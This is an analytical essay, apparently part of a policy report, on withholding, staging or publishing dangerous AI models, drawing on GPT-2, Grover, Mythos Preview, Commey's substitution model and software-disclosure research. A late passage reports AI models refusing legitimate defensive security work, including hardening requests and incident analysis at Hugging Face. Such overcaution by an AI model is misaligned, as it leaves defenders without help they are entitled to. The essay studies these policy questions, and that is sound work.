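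The hardest objection to answer seems to be that indefinite withholding also holds back defences. When researchers withheld the genetic sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin because no antitoxin existed, they also limited who could develop one. Under the baseline assumptions of Commey's model, a time-limited head start for defenders does better than either permanently controlled access or weights with minimal restrictions. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which developers open a model further as they demonstrate its safety.

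Withholding is therefore defensible for software only if it ends on a set date or once a condition is met, such as most of the affected systems having been repaired. For a pathogen with no treatment in prospect, any end date would be arbitrary. Supporters can still justify keeping the details from the public, but they need to share them with people who could develop a treatment. Lewis, Millett and colleagues suggest verifying who gets access to such information. Szilard's plan also allowed limited sharing, since the cooperating laboratories would have kept reading each other's manuscripts.

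## The case for giving defenders access first

A developer can also give a capability to chosen defenders first and release it to everyone once those defenders have had a chance to repair their systems. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) calls this "differential access", because the aim is to widen the gap between what defenders and attackers can do. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should make the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. She thinks this is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

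### From one flaw to a whole capability

The idea comes from coordinated disclosure, a way for researchers to report software flaws. Aspen Digital explicitly bases its proposal on this practice, calling it Responsible Advanced Access for AI models with strong cyber capabilities. The AI developer takes the place of the researcher who found the flaw, and software makers get the model early, as the volunteers in the earlier invoice example got early notice.

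Every step is harder with a model. The researcher knew whom to tell because one team maintained the component, but a model that finds flaws in all the major operating systems concerns almost everyone who writes or runs software. The volunteers could finish their job because one repair removed the flaw from every machine that installed it. People who use a model to find flaws never finish, however, because programmers keep writing new code and the next model will find flaws this one missed.

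A developer also has less control over timing than the researcher, who could choose when to publish unless someone else happened to make the same discovery first. The developer has to guess when rivals will catch up. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates that open-weight models generally lag by about eight months, a little longer than AISI's estimate for hacking skills. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) says that controlling the spread of a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

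Delaying a release helps defenders much less when they have nothing to repair in the meantime, and whether they do depends on the capability. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from software security without checking that they applied. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. But many misuses of AI exploit social habits that no software update will change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which works because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. The comparison with software security is closer for models that find software flaws, because programmers can patch those flaws.

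### The staged release of GPT-2

The first well-known attempt to apply the idea to an AI model involved a less repairable kind of capability. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from software security. The company feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts and spam. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but expected that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem.

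| 2019 | Largest model available | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The last stage came on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), 264 days after the announcement.

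In the meantime OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger models, after extensive negotiation according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). A group at Cornell found that readers gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest model. A group at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same.

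OpenAI also watched online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they had the skill to carry it out. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is weak evidence that the delay worked, because GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues also accepted that they could not see what states were doing, though they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

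The nine months also produced no fix. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing would flag 50,000 genuine posts a day on a website that received a million of them. Publishing the detector also let adversaries practise evading it.

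By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several voluntarily held back their models, and a student in Munich who had planned to publish his copy changed his mind after talking to other researchers. But two master's students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its own, partly to show how easily an attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a software flaw. By November others had released larger models than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

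Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers were mostly hostile to the experiment from the start, and that some suspected it was a bid for publicity.

### Grover

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington drew the opposite lesson from the same threat. Their 2019 paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, introduced Grover, a model that writes a news article from a headline. When Grover rewrote human propaganda, readers' average trustworthiness rating for the text rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

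Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, distinguishing them from human-written ones with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the best alternative. The team argued that keeping such generators private would leave defenders with little protection, because an attacker could train an equivalent for about $25,000 of computing.

Detection accuracy depended on which side had the bigger model, falling below 81 per cent when the generator was larger and exceeding 98 per cent when the detector was. Publishing a generator therefore helps defenders most against attackers who can't build or obtain a better one. Attackers can also run their articles through the detector and keep those it doesn't flag. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when the team filtered Grover's output this way, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to train on.

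In practice, the team was more cautious than its argument suggested. Rowan Zellers explained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the team published the smaller models but gave the largest only to research teams that applied, approving more than 30 of them. It published the largest model's weights some months later. So Grover's release also gave defenders access first, though the wait was shorter and more defenders were approved.

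### Lending the tool

The GPT-2 and Grover teams gave some outsiders the model weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed separating the model as a tool from the model as information, so that a developer can let people use it in certain ways without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it.

Shevlane argued that partial disclosure can't work this way, because no amount of technical information permits only good uses. Researchers at Microsoft once published a chatbot without the code that made it produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't use the chatbot without that code, but if they found replacement code online, they could use it without restriction. Shevlane thought the smaller versions of GPT-2 had a similar fault, since they were worse at both harmful and useful tasks.

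OpenAI hosted GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. It allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Coordinated disclosure ends in publication, but a developer that hosts its model can also end a period of restricted access by opening the model to the public with safeguards, without releasing the weights.

### Why the transition might favour attackers

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's argument for restricting the model in April 2026. They expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did, because defenders will use them to fix flaws before new code ships. Over the next few years, however, attackers could benefit more if laboratories release such models carelessly.

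The worry rests on how suddenly the capability arrived. In one test, Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws it had found, partly because Anthropic had people check the serious ones before reporting them.

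Suppose a large program contains 1,000 old flaws that an AI model can find. Its maintainers repair 20 a week, and new code adds two more each week. If they have the model for 26 weeks before attackers do, 532 flaws remain when attackers get it. If they can repair only four a week, 948 remain, and the head start has barely reduced the number. In the long run, checking new code before release stops the number from growing, which is why Anthropic is optimistic.

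The forecast depends on the transition ending. Mythos Preview found a weakness in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. A better model may find flaws that Mythos missed, so defenders may need a new head start with each better model. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that AI had on balance helped defenders so far but warned against assuming that this would last. One reason was that the rising cost of running the best models may favour rich attackers, who can concentrate on a few valuable targets.

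### Who gets in, and who decides

Ee and Kraprayoon suggest choosing defenders by reach, which favours cloud companies and security firms that protect many customers at once, or by consequences, which favours water and electricity suppliers, whose failure would do immediate and widespread harm. A cloud company can use a model without help, but a water utility needs a finished tool and probably an engineer to install it. They would have governments pay to support both groups.

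So far developers have mostly decided for themselves who gets early access. Anthropic began with a small group, while OpenAI has argued for wider access with graduated checks. Zellers admitted that his team had written its rules "in a completely unilateral way" and that checking applicants took a lot of time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" make the decision instead. Auditors could then report unflattering results without fear that the developer would cut them off. The board would need to see the developer's confidential test results, and it would have to decide quickly, because defenders lose some of their head start while it deliberates.

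### How long, and what ends it

The length of a restriction is, by itself, a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Commey treats the restriction as a race in which chosen defenders must install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year restriction succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. A restriction that never ended would do hardly any better, because attackers would nearly always find a substitute first.

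If, on the same assumptions, defenders take six months on average and attackers take a year, a six-month restriction succeeds 52 per cent of the time, a one-year restriction 63 per cent, and a two-year restriction 67 per cent. The second year adds only four percentage points and delays everyone else's access. Spending money on faster repairs would probably achieve more.

A developer can end the restriction on a fixed date or once defenders have repaired an agreed share of systems. A fixed date puts pressure on slow software makers, as a disclosure deadline does, but it may come before the repairs are finished. A repair target avoids that problem, but it gives companies with exclusive access a reason to delay. A sensible compromise might be a date that the developer can extend once, for a published reason. Under any of these plans, the developer has little reason to keep its restriction if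 a rival releases an equivalent model first.

### Objections from both sides

Supporters of publishing object that managed access lets the developer choose which defenders benefit. Ee and Kraprayoon favour managed access but concede much of this. They write that the approach divides AI "haves and have-nots", delays the benefits of new models and makes developers' claims harder to verify. They add that the first group to which Anthropic gave access was weighted towards American companies, although much of the world's important digital infrastructure is elsewhere.

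Shevlane responds to the wider complaint that restricting access centralises power. He argues that publishing a model's weights lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it, and he would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. That is a fair answer to the claim that open weights are democratic, but it does little for a hospital outside the chosen group, which can neither use the model nor influence how others use it until someone sets up such a body.

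Supporters of withholding worry about leaks. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days. If 50 organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent. With 200 organisations, it is about 87 per cent. Admitting more defenders makes the scheme fairer but also makes a leak more likely, which is a strong reason to give them access to a hosted model instead of the weights.

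They also fear that the restriction will end before defenders are ready. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to China's experience of Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended.

Coordinated disclosure, the practice this position copies, is under strain. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) replied to an open-source maintainer who was tempted to stop keeping AI-found flaws secret while he fixed them. The maintainer reasoned that anyone with a similar model could find them just as easily, and Coopersmith observed that other overloaded maintainers seemed to agree. If they are right, private notice of a single flaw now gives maintainers very little time to fix it before attackers find it too. Early access to the model may help more, because it lets maintainers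 search their own code before attackers can.

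## A model of who is delayed by withholding

People who disagree about whether to publish a dangerous model often agree about what it can do. They disagree about three mostly factual questions: how soon attackers could get something equally good elsewhere, how soon defenders could, and what each group would do with it.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe list factors that affect whether publishing knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. They consider whether each group would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and whether they could apply it. For defenders, they also consider how many more people would work on a solution if the knowledge were published, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

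Publication helps moderately skilled attackers the most, because unskilled attackers can't apply most research and the most skilled can do the research themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what a laboratory publishes. A new insight helps skilled attackers who would have missed it. Code helps less skilled attackers, since experts could write it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. It can therefore be reasonable to publish a paper and withhold the weights.

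The questions about solutions are why Shevlane and Dafoe warn against borrowing conclusions from software security. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Publishing a software flaw usually leads to a patch, but the only complete remedy for this flaw was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Designs for uranium centrifuges are a more extreme case, because they help a country build a bomb but don't help anyone build a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

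### Rates of finding a substitute

In July 2026 Commey turned several of these questions into a mathematical model. A laboratory has already built a dangerous AI model and chooses one of four policies:

1. Withhold the weights and offer only hosted or vetted access.
2. Give chosen defenders access first, then publish the weights with safeguards.
3. Publish the weights immediately, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
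4. Publish them immediately with minimal restrictions.

While the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate λ_S and ordinary defenders at a rate λ_D. The average search takes 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for attackers, or just over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, or about 17 months. If a group has several independent routes, their rates add. For example, attackers might steal the weights at a rate of 0.3, train an imitation at 0.4 and get a foreign equivalent at 0.25, for a total of 0.95.

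Commey assumes that a group still searching for a substitute has the same chance of finding one every month. The probability that it has none after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*).

To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate ρ, the total is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

At the illustrative rates and ρ = 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86, so withholding gives attackers an advantage of about two discounted months. Discounted access always rises with λ, so sophisticated attackers have the advantage exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

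Withholding a capability may still be the right choice even if it delays defenders longer than attackers. If attackers needed ten years on average to find a substitute and defenders needed eleven, attackers would have an advantage, but withholding would keep the capability from most attackers for years.

### Who gains from publication

In the basic model, everyone can use the weights as soon as the laboratory publishes them. Publication therefore adds most for groups that would otherwise still be searching. If the capability has usefulness *q* to a group, publication adds an expected

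*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

by time *t*. The table shows the gains after one year. The capability is equally useful to both sides in the first two cases, but five times as useful to attackers in the third.

| Case | λ_S | λ_D | Gain to sophisticated attackers | Gain to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes somewhat faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
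| Attackers are faster and have more use for it | 2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The first case is the one supporters of publishing have in mind. At the rates in that case, attackers would gain more than defenders if the capability were at least 1.3 times as useful to them as to defenders. In the second case, attackers gain almost four times as much as defenders from publication, because most defenders would have found a substitute anyway. In the third, attackers gain more even though they are the faster group.

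The table leaves out opportunistic attackers. Their rate of finding a substitute is close to zero, so publication gives them nearly the full value of the capability, or about 1.0 on the same scale. Suppose that one unit of capability prevents 100 units of harm in defenders' hands and causes 100 in sophisticated attackers' hands. In the first case, publication prevents 50 units and causes 39, a net benefit of 11. Publication then does more harm than good if opportunists would together cause more than 11 units, about a ninth of the harm sophisticated attackers would cause with one full unit of capability.

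Commey counts a rival's release as one way to get a substitute for a withheld capability. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the possibility that someone else will publish, because everyone could use it as an excuse to publish, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Commey's approach suits a laboratory acting alone, which has to take its rivals' plans as given. Shevlane and Dafoe's approach suits a government or a group of laboratories writing a common rule, because the rule could change those plans.

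The prospect of a rival's release makes the decision to publish or withhold matter less, but doesn't change which groups publication favours. Suppose a rival will probably publish an equivalent model that everyone can use, after eight months on average (a rate of 1.5 a year). After a year, the gains from the first laboratory's publication fall to 0.09 for sophisticated attackers, 0.11 for defenders and 0.22 for opportunists. All three shrink by the same proportion.

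### When publishing overtakes withholding

The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the less withholding achieves against them. Commey proves that, in a simplified version of the model, there is at most one substitution rate at which publishing becomes the better policy.

There may be no such rate. If sophisticated attackers could get a substitute instantly, they would have the capability under either policy, so they wouldn't affect the comparison. Publishing would then be better only if its benefits to defenders and other users exceeded the harm from opportunists plus any irreversible loss. If they didn't, withholding would be better however quickly sophisticated attackers could get a substitute. The argument that sophisticated attackers have substitutes therefore can't settle on its own whether to publish.

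Where a threshold exists, it is

λ_S* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

If sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute, withholding would have some net advantage over publishing. θ is that advantage divided by the harm these attackers would do with the model. If θ is 0.7 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 0.82 a year, so publishing is better if these attackers take less than about 15 months on average to find a substitute. If opportunists are more dangerous and θ is 0.9, publishing is better only if sophisticated attackers find one in under four months on average.

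### Whether defenders finish first

Similar rates give the chance that chosen defenders finish installing protection ahead of both attackers and the public release. Let μ be the rate at which these defenders finish, and let τ be the time until release.

The probability that defenders finish in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*)d*t*. The probability that attackers still have no substitute at that point is e^(−λ_S*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from 0 to τ gives

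μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first part is the probability that defenders would win a race with no deadline. The second is the probability that at least one side finishes before the public release.

The earlier example of a one-year restriction that succeeds 11 per cent of the time uses μ = 0.5 and λ_S = 4 (0.111 × 0.989). With Commey's illustrative rates of μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95, a five-month head start succeeds about 55 per cent of the time (0.725 × 0.762). Doubling the head start to ten months raises that figure to 68 per cent, while instead doubling the speed at which defenders install protection raises it to 77 per cent.

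These figures are optimistic because Commey treats the chosen defenders as one group whose protection works as soon as it is ready. If their products run on only half the systems at risk, even a successful head start leaves the other half exposed. The calculation also leaves out faulty repairs and leaks.

Landolt and colleagues are more confident that a head start helps defenders. They had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate, from published tests, how often successive AI models would succeed at each step of attack and defence. They then used these estimates in a game between an attacker and a defender. Giving both sides Mythos Preview instead of the much older GPT-4o raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender little better off. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the frequency was 0.26.

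They then varied the estimates to reflect the experts' disagreement. For each of four successive model releases, a head start was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of the trials. For Mythos Preview, the best length was 24 weeks. Arora, Telang and Xu had reached a similar conclusion about software flaws: the best disclosure deadline is neither immediate nor indefinite.

But the attacker in this game can't get the new capability until the laboratory releases it. At Commey's illustrative rate, sophisticated attackers would have a 35 per cent chance of finding a substitute within those 24 weeks. The ideal head start also depends on the losses from delay, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume. Their result is stronger evidence that a head start can help than that it should last 24 weeks.

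### The simulation

Commey compared all four policies using a fuller version of the model, in which harm rises increasingly steeply as attackers' lead over defenders grows. At the illustrative values, the best policy was a head start of 1.72 years. Immediate publication with safeguards was a close second, followed by withholding and then publication with minimal restrictions.

Commey then varied 11 of the inputs together, testing 2,048 combinations. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.8 per cent of them, a head start in 32.1 per cent, withholding in 15.9 per cent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 8.2 per cent.

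Commey spread the combinations evenly over chosen ranges, without judging which were more likely to be true. These shares therefore aren't probabilities, and the 43.8 per cent isn't the chance that publishing with safeguards is right. The shares also depend on the ranges chosen. Withholding was best in 30.4 per cent of combinations with wider ranges, and in only 6.25 per cent with narrower ones.

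The next table shows what changes the result. It divides the combinations into quarters by the value of one input and shows how often withholding was best in the lowest and highest quarters.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 0.8% | 38.4% |
| Speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes | 25.7% | 11.4% |
| Irreversible losses under withholding, such as from a break-in at the provider | 23.8% | 9.9% |

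Within these ranges, harm from opportunists affected the case for withholding far more than sophisticated attackers' access to substitutes did, although the public debate is mostly about substitutes. Safeguards matter because they reduce misuse by opportunists, even though a sophisticated attacker can remove them. Commey's illustrative values assume that safeguards prevent 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and hinder 13 per cent of defensive work. If they prevented little misuse or hindered much more defensive work, publishing without them would be better.

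The model represents irreversible loss as a single number, which Commey chose rather than estimated. Anyone who thinks that publishing an AI model could lead to an epidemic can set that number so high that withholding always ranks first. The model shows what follows from that belief but can't test it. In a revised version, Commey also varied the size of each policy's benefits and concluded that the ranking of policies depends as much on benefits and extreme losses as on how fast attackers find substitutes.

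### Assumptions that could fail

Assuming a constant monthly chance of finding a substitute is convenient but unrealistic, because substitutes often arrive suddenly. A rival's release can supply thousands of attackers and defenders on the same day, but Commey treats each group's search as independent. This matters most for a head start, which could look safe for months and then suddenly fail.

Commey also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. But GLM-5.3 could be an adequate substitute for Mythos 5 in finding flaws and an inadequate one in building exploits. Estimating a single rate for "cyber capability" would hide this difference.

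The basic model makes publishing weights look better than it is when the weights are hard to use. Moonshot, a Chinese company, recommends running its open model Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which a small water company won't have. When Commey let attackers and defenders take different amounts of time to start using published weights, publishing did worse if defenders were slower.

Commey also leaves out the help that published repairs give attackers, and so probably overstates the value of wider participation. Landolt and colleagues include this help in their game.

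### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six things that the model needs and that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different kinds of defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long defenders take to turn access into tested protection on real systems.
4. How many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
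5. How much more defensive work wider participation would produce, and whether it costs more to turn a capability into attacks or into protection.
6. How often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

Supporters of publishing expect attackers to find substitutes for withheld capabilities quickly and defenders to find them slowly. They also expect wider participation to produce many more repairs. Supporters of withholding expect a public release to enable many new attackers, or a few who could do irreversible damage. Supporters of giving chosen defenders a head start expect them to install protection before attackers catch up.

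Existing evidence covers parts of the list. AISI's estimate of the lag between closed and open models shows roughly when a comparable model becomes available to download, but not when a criminal gang gets one working or whether a spy agency stole a better model months earlier. On the third item, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that software makers with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed more flaws and fixed them as quickly as before, but it could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

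Whether attack or repair is harder seems to vary from case to case. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave AI systems attack and repair tasks with unpublished solutions in five software environments. Average scores were higher for repair in two environments and for attack in three. In the most lopsided environment, the systems scored 0.60 for attack and 0.08 for repair.

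They also tested three systems on 209 published flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, while GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178. The stronger system was much better at attack but hardly better at repair. Some of the repairs may not have lasted. In a separate experiment, Heldt and colleagues ran 524 checks after a defending system had stopped the original exploit, and another exploit worked in 92 of them. These scores can't be used directly as Commey's *q*, because the attack and repair tasks had different standards of success and the researchers chose software they knew well.

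Safeguards do hinder defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending live systems in an American college competition. The models refused, or gave only vague help, in 12.2 per cent of all cases and in 43.8 per cent of requests about making a system harder to attack. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they were authorised to do the work, against 11.6 per cent of the rest. All three models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

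Such refusals led Hugging Face to use a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, during the attack of July 2026. Its staff were investigating more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, and the commercial models they tried first refused to analyse the attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey treats this only as an example, because Hugging Face did not name the providers and nobody has estimated how often such refusals happen or how long getting an exception would have taken.

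## Software flaws: whether disclosure speeds attacks more than repairs

Nobody has measured how publishing an AI model changes the number of attacks, but researchers have come much closer to measuring the effect of disclosing software flaws. They have compared how quickly software makers fix flaws with and without publicity, counted attacks before and after disclosure, and estimated how often a second person finds the same flaw. Most of their data predate AI tools that can write exploits.

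### From secrecy to deadlines

Private reporting had let software makers leave flaws unrepaired for years. Full disclosure made them act faster but exposed users to attack. In October 2000, CERT adopted a compromise. It would tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair was ready, with exceptions for unusual cases.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software from any company, began in 2014 with a 90-day deadline for repairs. That was twice as long as CERT's, but the team enforced it even against Microsoft and Apple. In 2015 it began allowing 14 extra days to makers that were about to ship a repair. Since 2021, if a maker repairs a flaw within the 90 days, Project Zero has waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the repair first.

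Software makers took 52 days on average to repair the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, according to Ryan Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022). Schoen had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from makers' own spending on security.

### How long a maker should have

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treated the deadline as a way to influence the maker. In their model, a public body such as CERT sets a protected period of *T* days, and the maker chooses the day *r* on which it releases a repair. An earlier repair costs the maker more. A later one costs users more, especially after day *T*, when every attacker knows about the flaw. If *C* is the cost of the repair and *L* is the users' losses, society wants to minimise

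*C*(*r*) + *L*(*r*, *T*)

but the maker minimises

*C*(*r*) + *s* × *L*(*r*, *T*)

where *s* is the share of the losses that the maker feels itself, for instance through lost customers. Because *s* is usually well below one, a maker without a deadline tends to repair too late.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the deadline works. A repair on day *r* costs the maker 3,600/*r* units. Users lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers have found it anyway, and 4 units a day while it is public and unrepaired. The maker bears a quarter of these losses.

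| Deadline | Day of repair | Cost of repair | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 90 days | 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 45 days | 60 | 60 | 105 | 165 |
| Immediate publication | 60 | 60 | 240 | 300 |

Immediate publication halves the time to repair but is still the worst policy in the table. A deadline before day 60 exposes users to attack without speeding up the repair, because finishing sooner would cost the software maker more than its share of the losses.

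The 60-day figure depends entirely on the invented numbers. The more general result is that the best deadline is shorter than the time the maker would take if left alone, and sometimes falls on the day of the repair. Arora and colleagues also found that giving makers more time doesn't always produce better repairs.

Some users can protect themselves without a repair, for example by switching off a feature. They gain from an early warning, so a public body that takes them into account will shorten the deadline for publishing the flaw. But users who can't protect themselves then spend longer facing attackers who know about the flaw, and total losses can rise. A bank with its own security staff may therefore want earlier publication than is good for a clinic that has none.

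### What publicity does to makers

The model needs two facts from the real world: how much publication hurries makers, and how much it helps attackers.

The best evidence on how software makers respond to disclosure comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined CERT's records with those of SecurityFocus, which ran the Bugtraq mailing list, and found that a maker's chance of releasing a repair on any given day rose to nearly two and a half times its previous level once a flaw was public. For a maker with a 1 per cent chance each day, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

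Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source companies. The result held in another public dataset. But people may have been quicker to publicise flaws that were easy to fix, which would exaggerate the effect of disclosure. The data also cover when repairs were released, not when users installed them.

### What publicity does to attackers

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers published at once with flaws they first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms, recorded in 2006 and 2007. When a flaw was published at once, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attackers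 also stopped sooner.

In an article for the LSE's business blog, the two researchers attribute the earlier end of attacks to faster countermeasures. Attackers give up on a flaw when they can no longer exploit it, so defenders must have reacted more quickly too. The researchers decline to conclude that private reporting is better, and note that weaker or poorer groups may suffer more of the harm from disclosure.

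A firm that can react within days loses little when a wave of attacks comes early and benefits when it ends early, but a clinic whose contractor comes once a month is exposed to the whole wave. The 960 firms all had monitoring equipment, so they were probably better prepared than most clinics. Their alerts also show only that someone attempted an attack, not that it succeeded. The same number of attacks could therefore do different amounts of damage.

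Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure helped attackers more when security staff had many flaws to deal with. By that measure, 2026 is a bad year for full disclosure. Cyber Daily (2026) reported that disclosures for the year to date had risen by 563 per cent for Chrome, 181 per cent for VMware and 170 per cent for Apache.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. For each known flaw, they identified the malicious files that exploited it and searched Symantec's records of downloads on 11 million Windows computers for the date those files first appeared. They found 18 such flaws, only seven of which security researchers had previously recognised as zero-days.

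The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

This figure is the top of the range and measures growth from almost nothing. Bilge and Dumitras counted new variants of malicious files, not victims, and attackers can easily produce variants by repackaging the same exploit. They doubt repackaging explains the whole increase, and think other attackers were copying exploits that had proved to work. Their method also missed most attacks through websites and covered only Symantec customers who had agreed to share data.

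The two studies seem to disagree about whether disclosure increases attacks because they compare different things. All the flaws Mitra and Ransbotham studied eventually became public, so the choice between full and limited disclosure changed the timing of attacks. Bilge and Dumitras compared the same flaws before and after disclosure, which changed how many attackers knew about them. Before disclosure, a few attackers used each flaw against a few targets for most of a year, and afterwards many attackers used it against anyone who hadn't installed the repair. Publication had much the same effect in the earlier example of a thousand firms, where it weakened the state group but let opportunists attack.

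The evidence on published exploit code is thinner. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*, studied about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018. Attackers exploited 5.5 per cent of them. Exploit code was public for about 13 per cent of all the flaws and for half of the exploited ones. These figures imply that attackers exploited roughly one in five of the flaws with public code and one in thirty of the rest.

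Published code may account for some of that difference, but the comparison can't show how much, because the same flaws tend to attract both researchers and criminals. It does show that withholding code from the public often doesn't stop attackers, since half of the exploited flaws had no public code.

### Whether someone else will find it

Keeping a flaw secret works best when nobody else is likely to find it. The two main estimates of that likelihood, both from 2017, differ by a factor of two to four.

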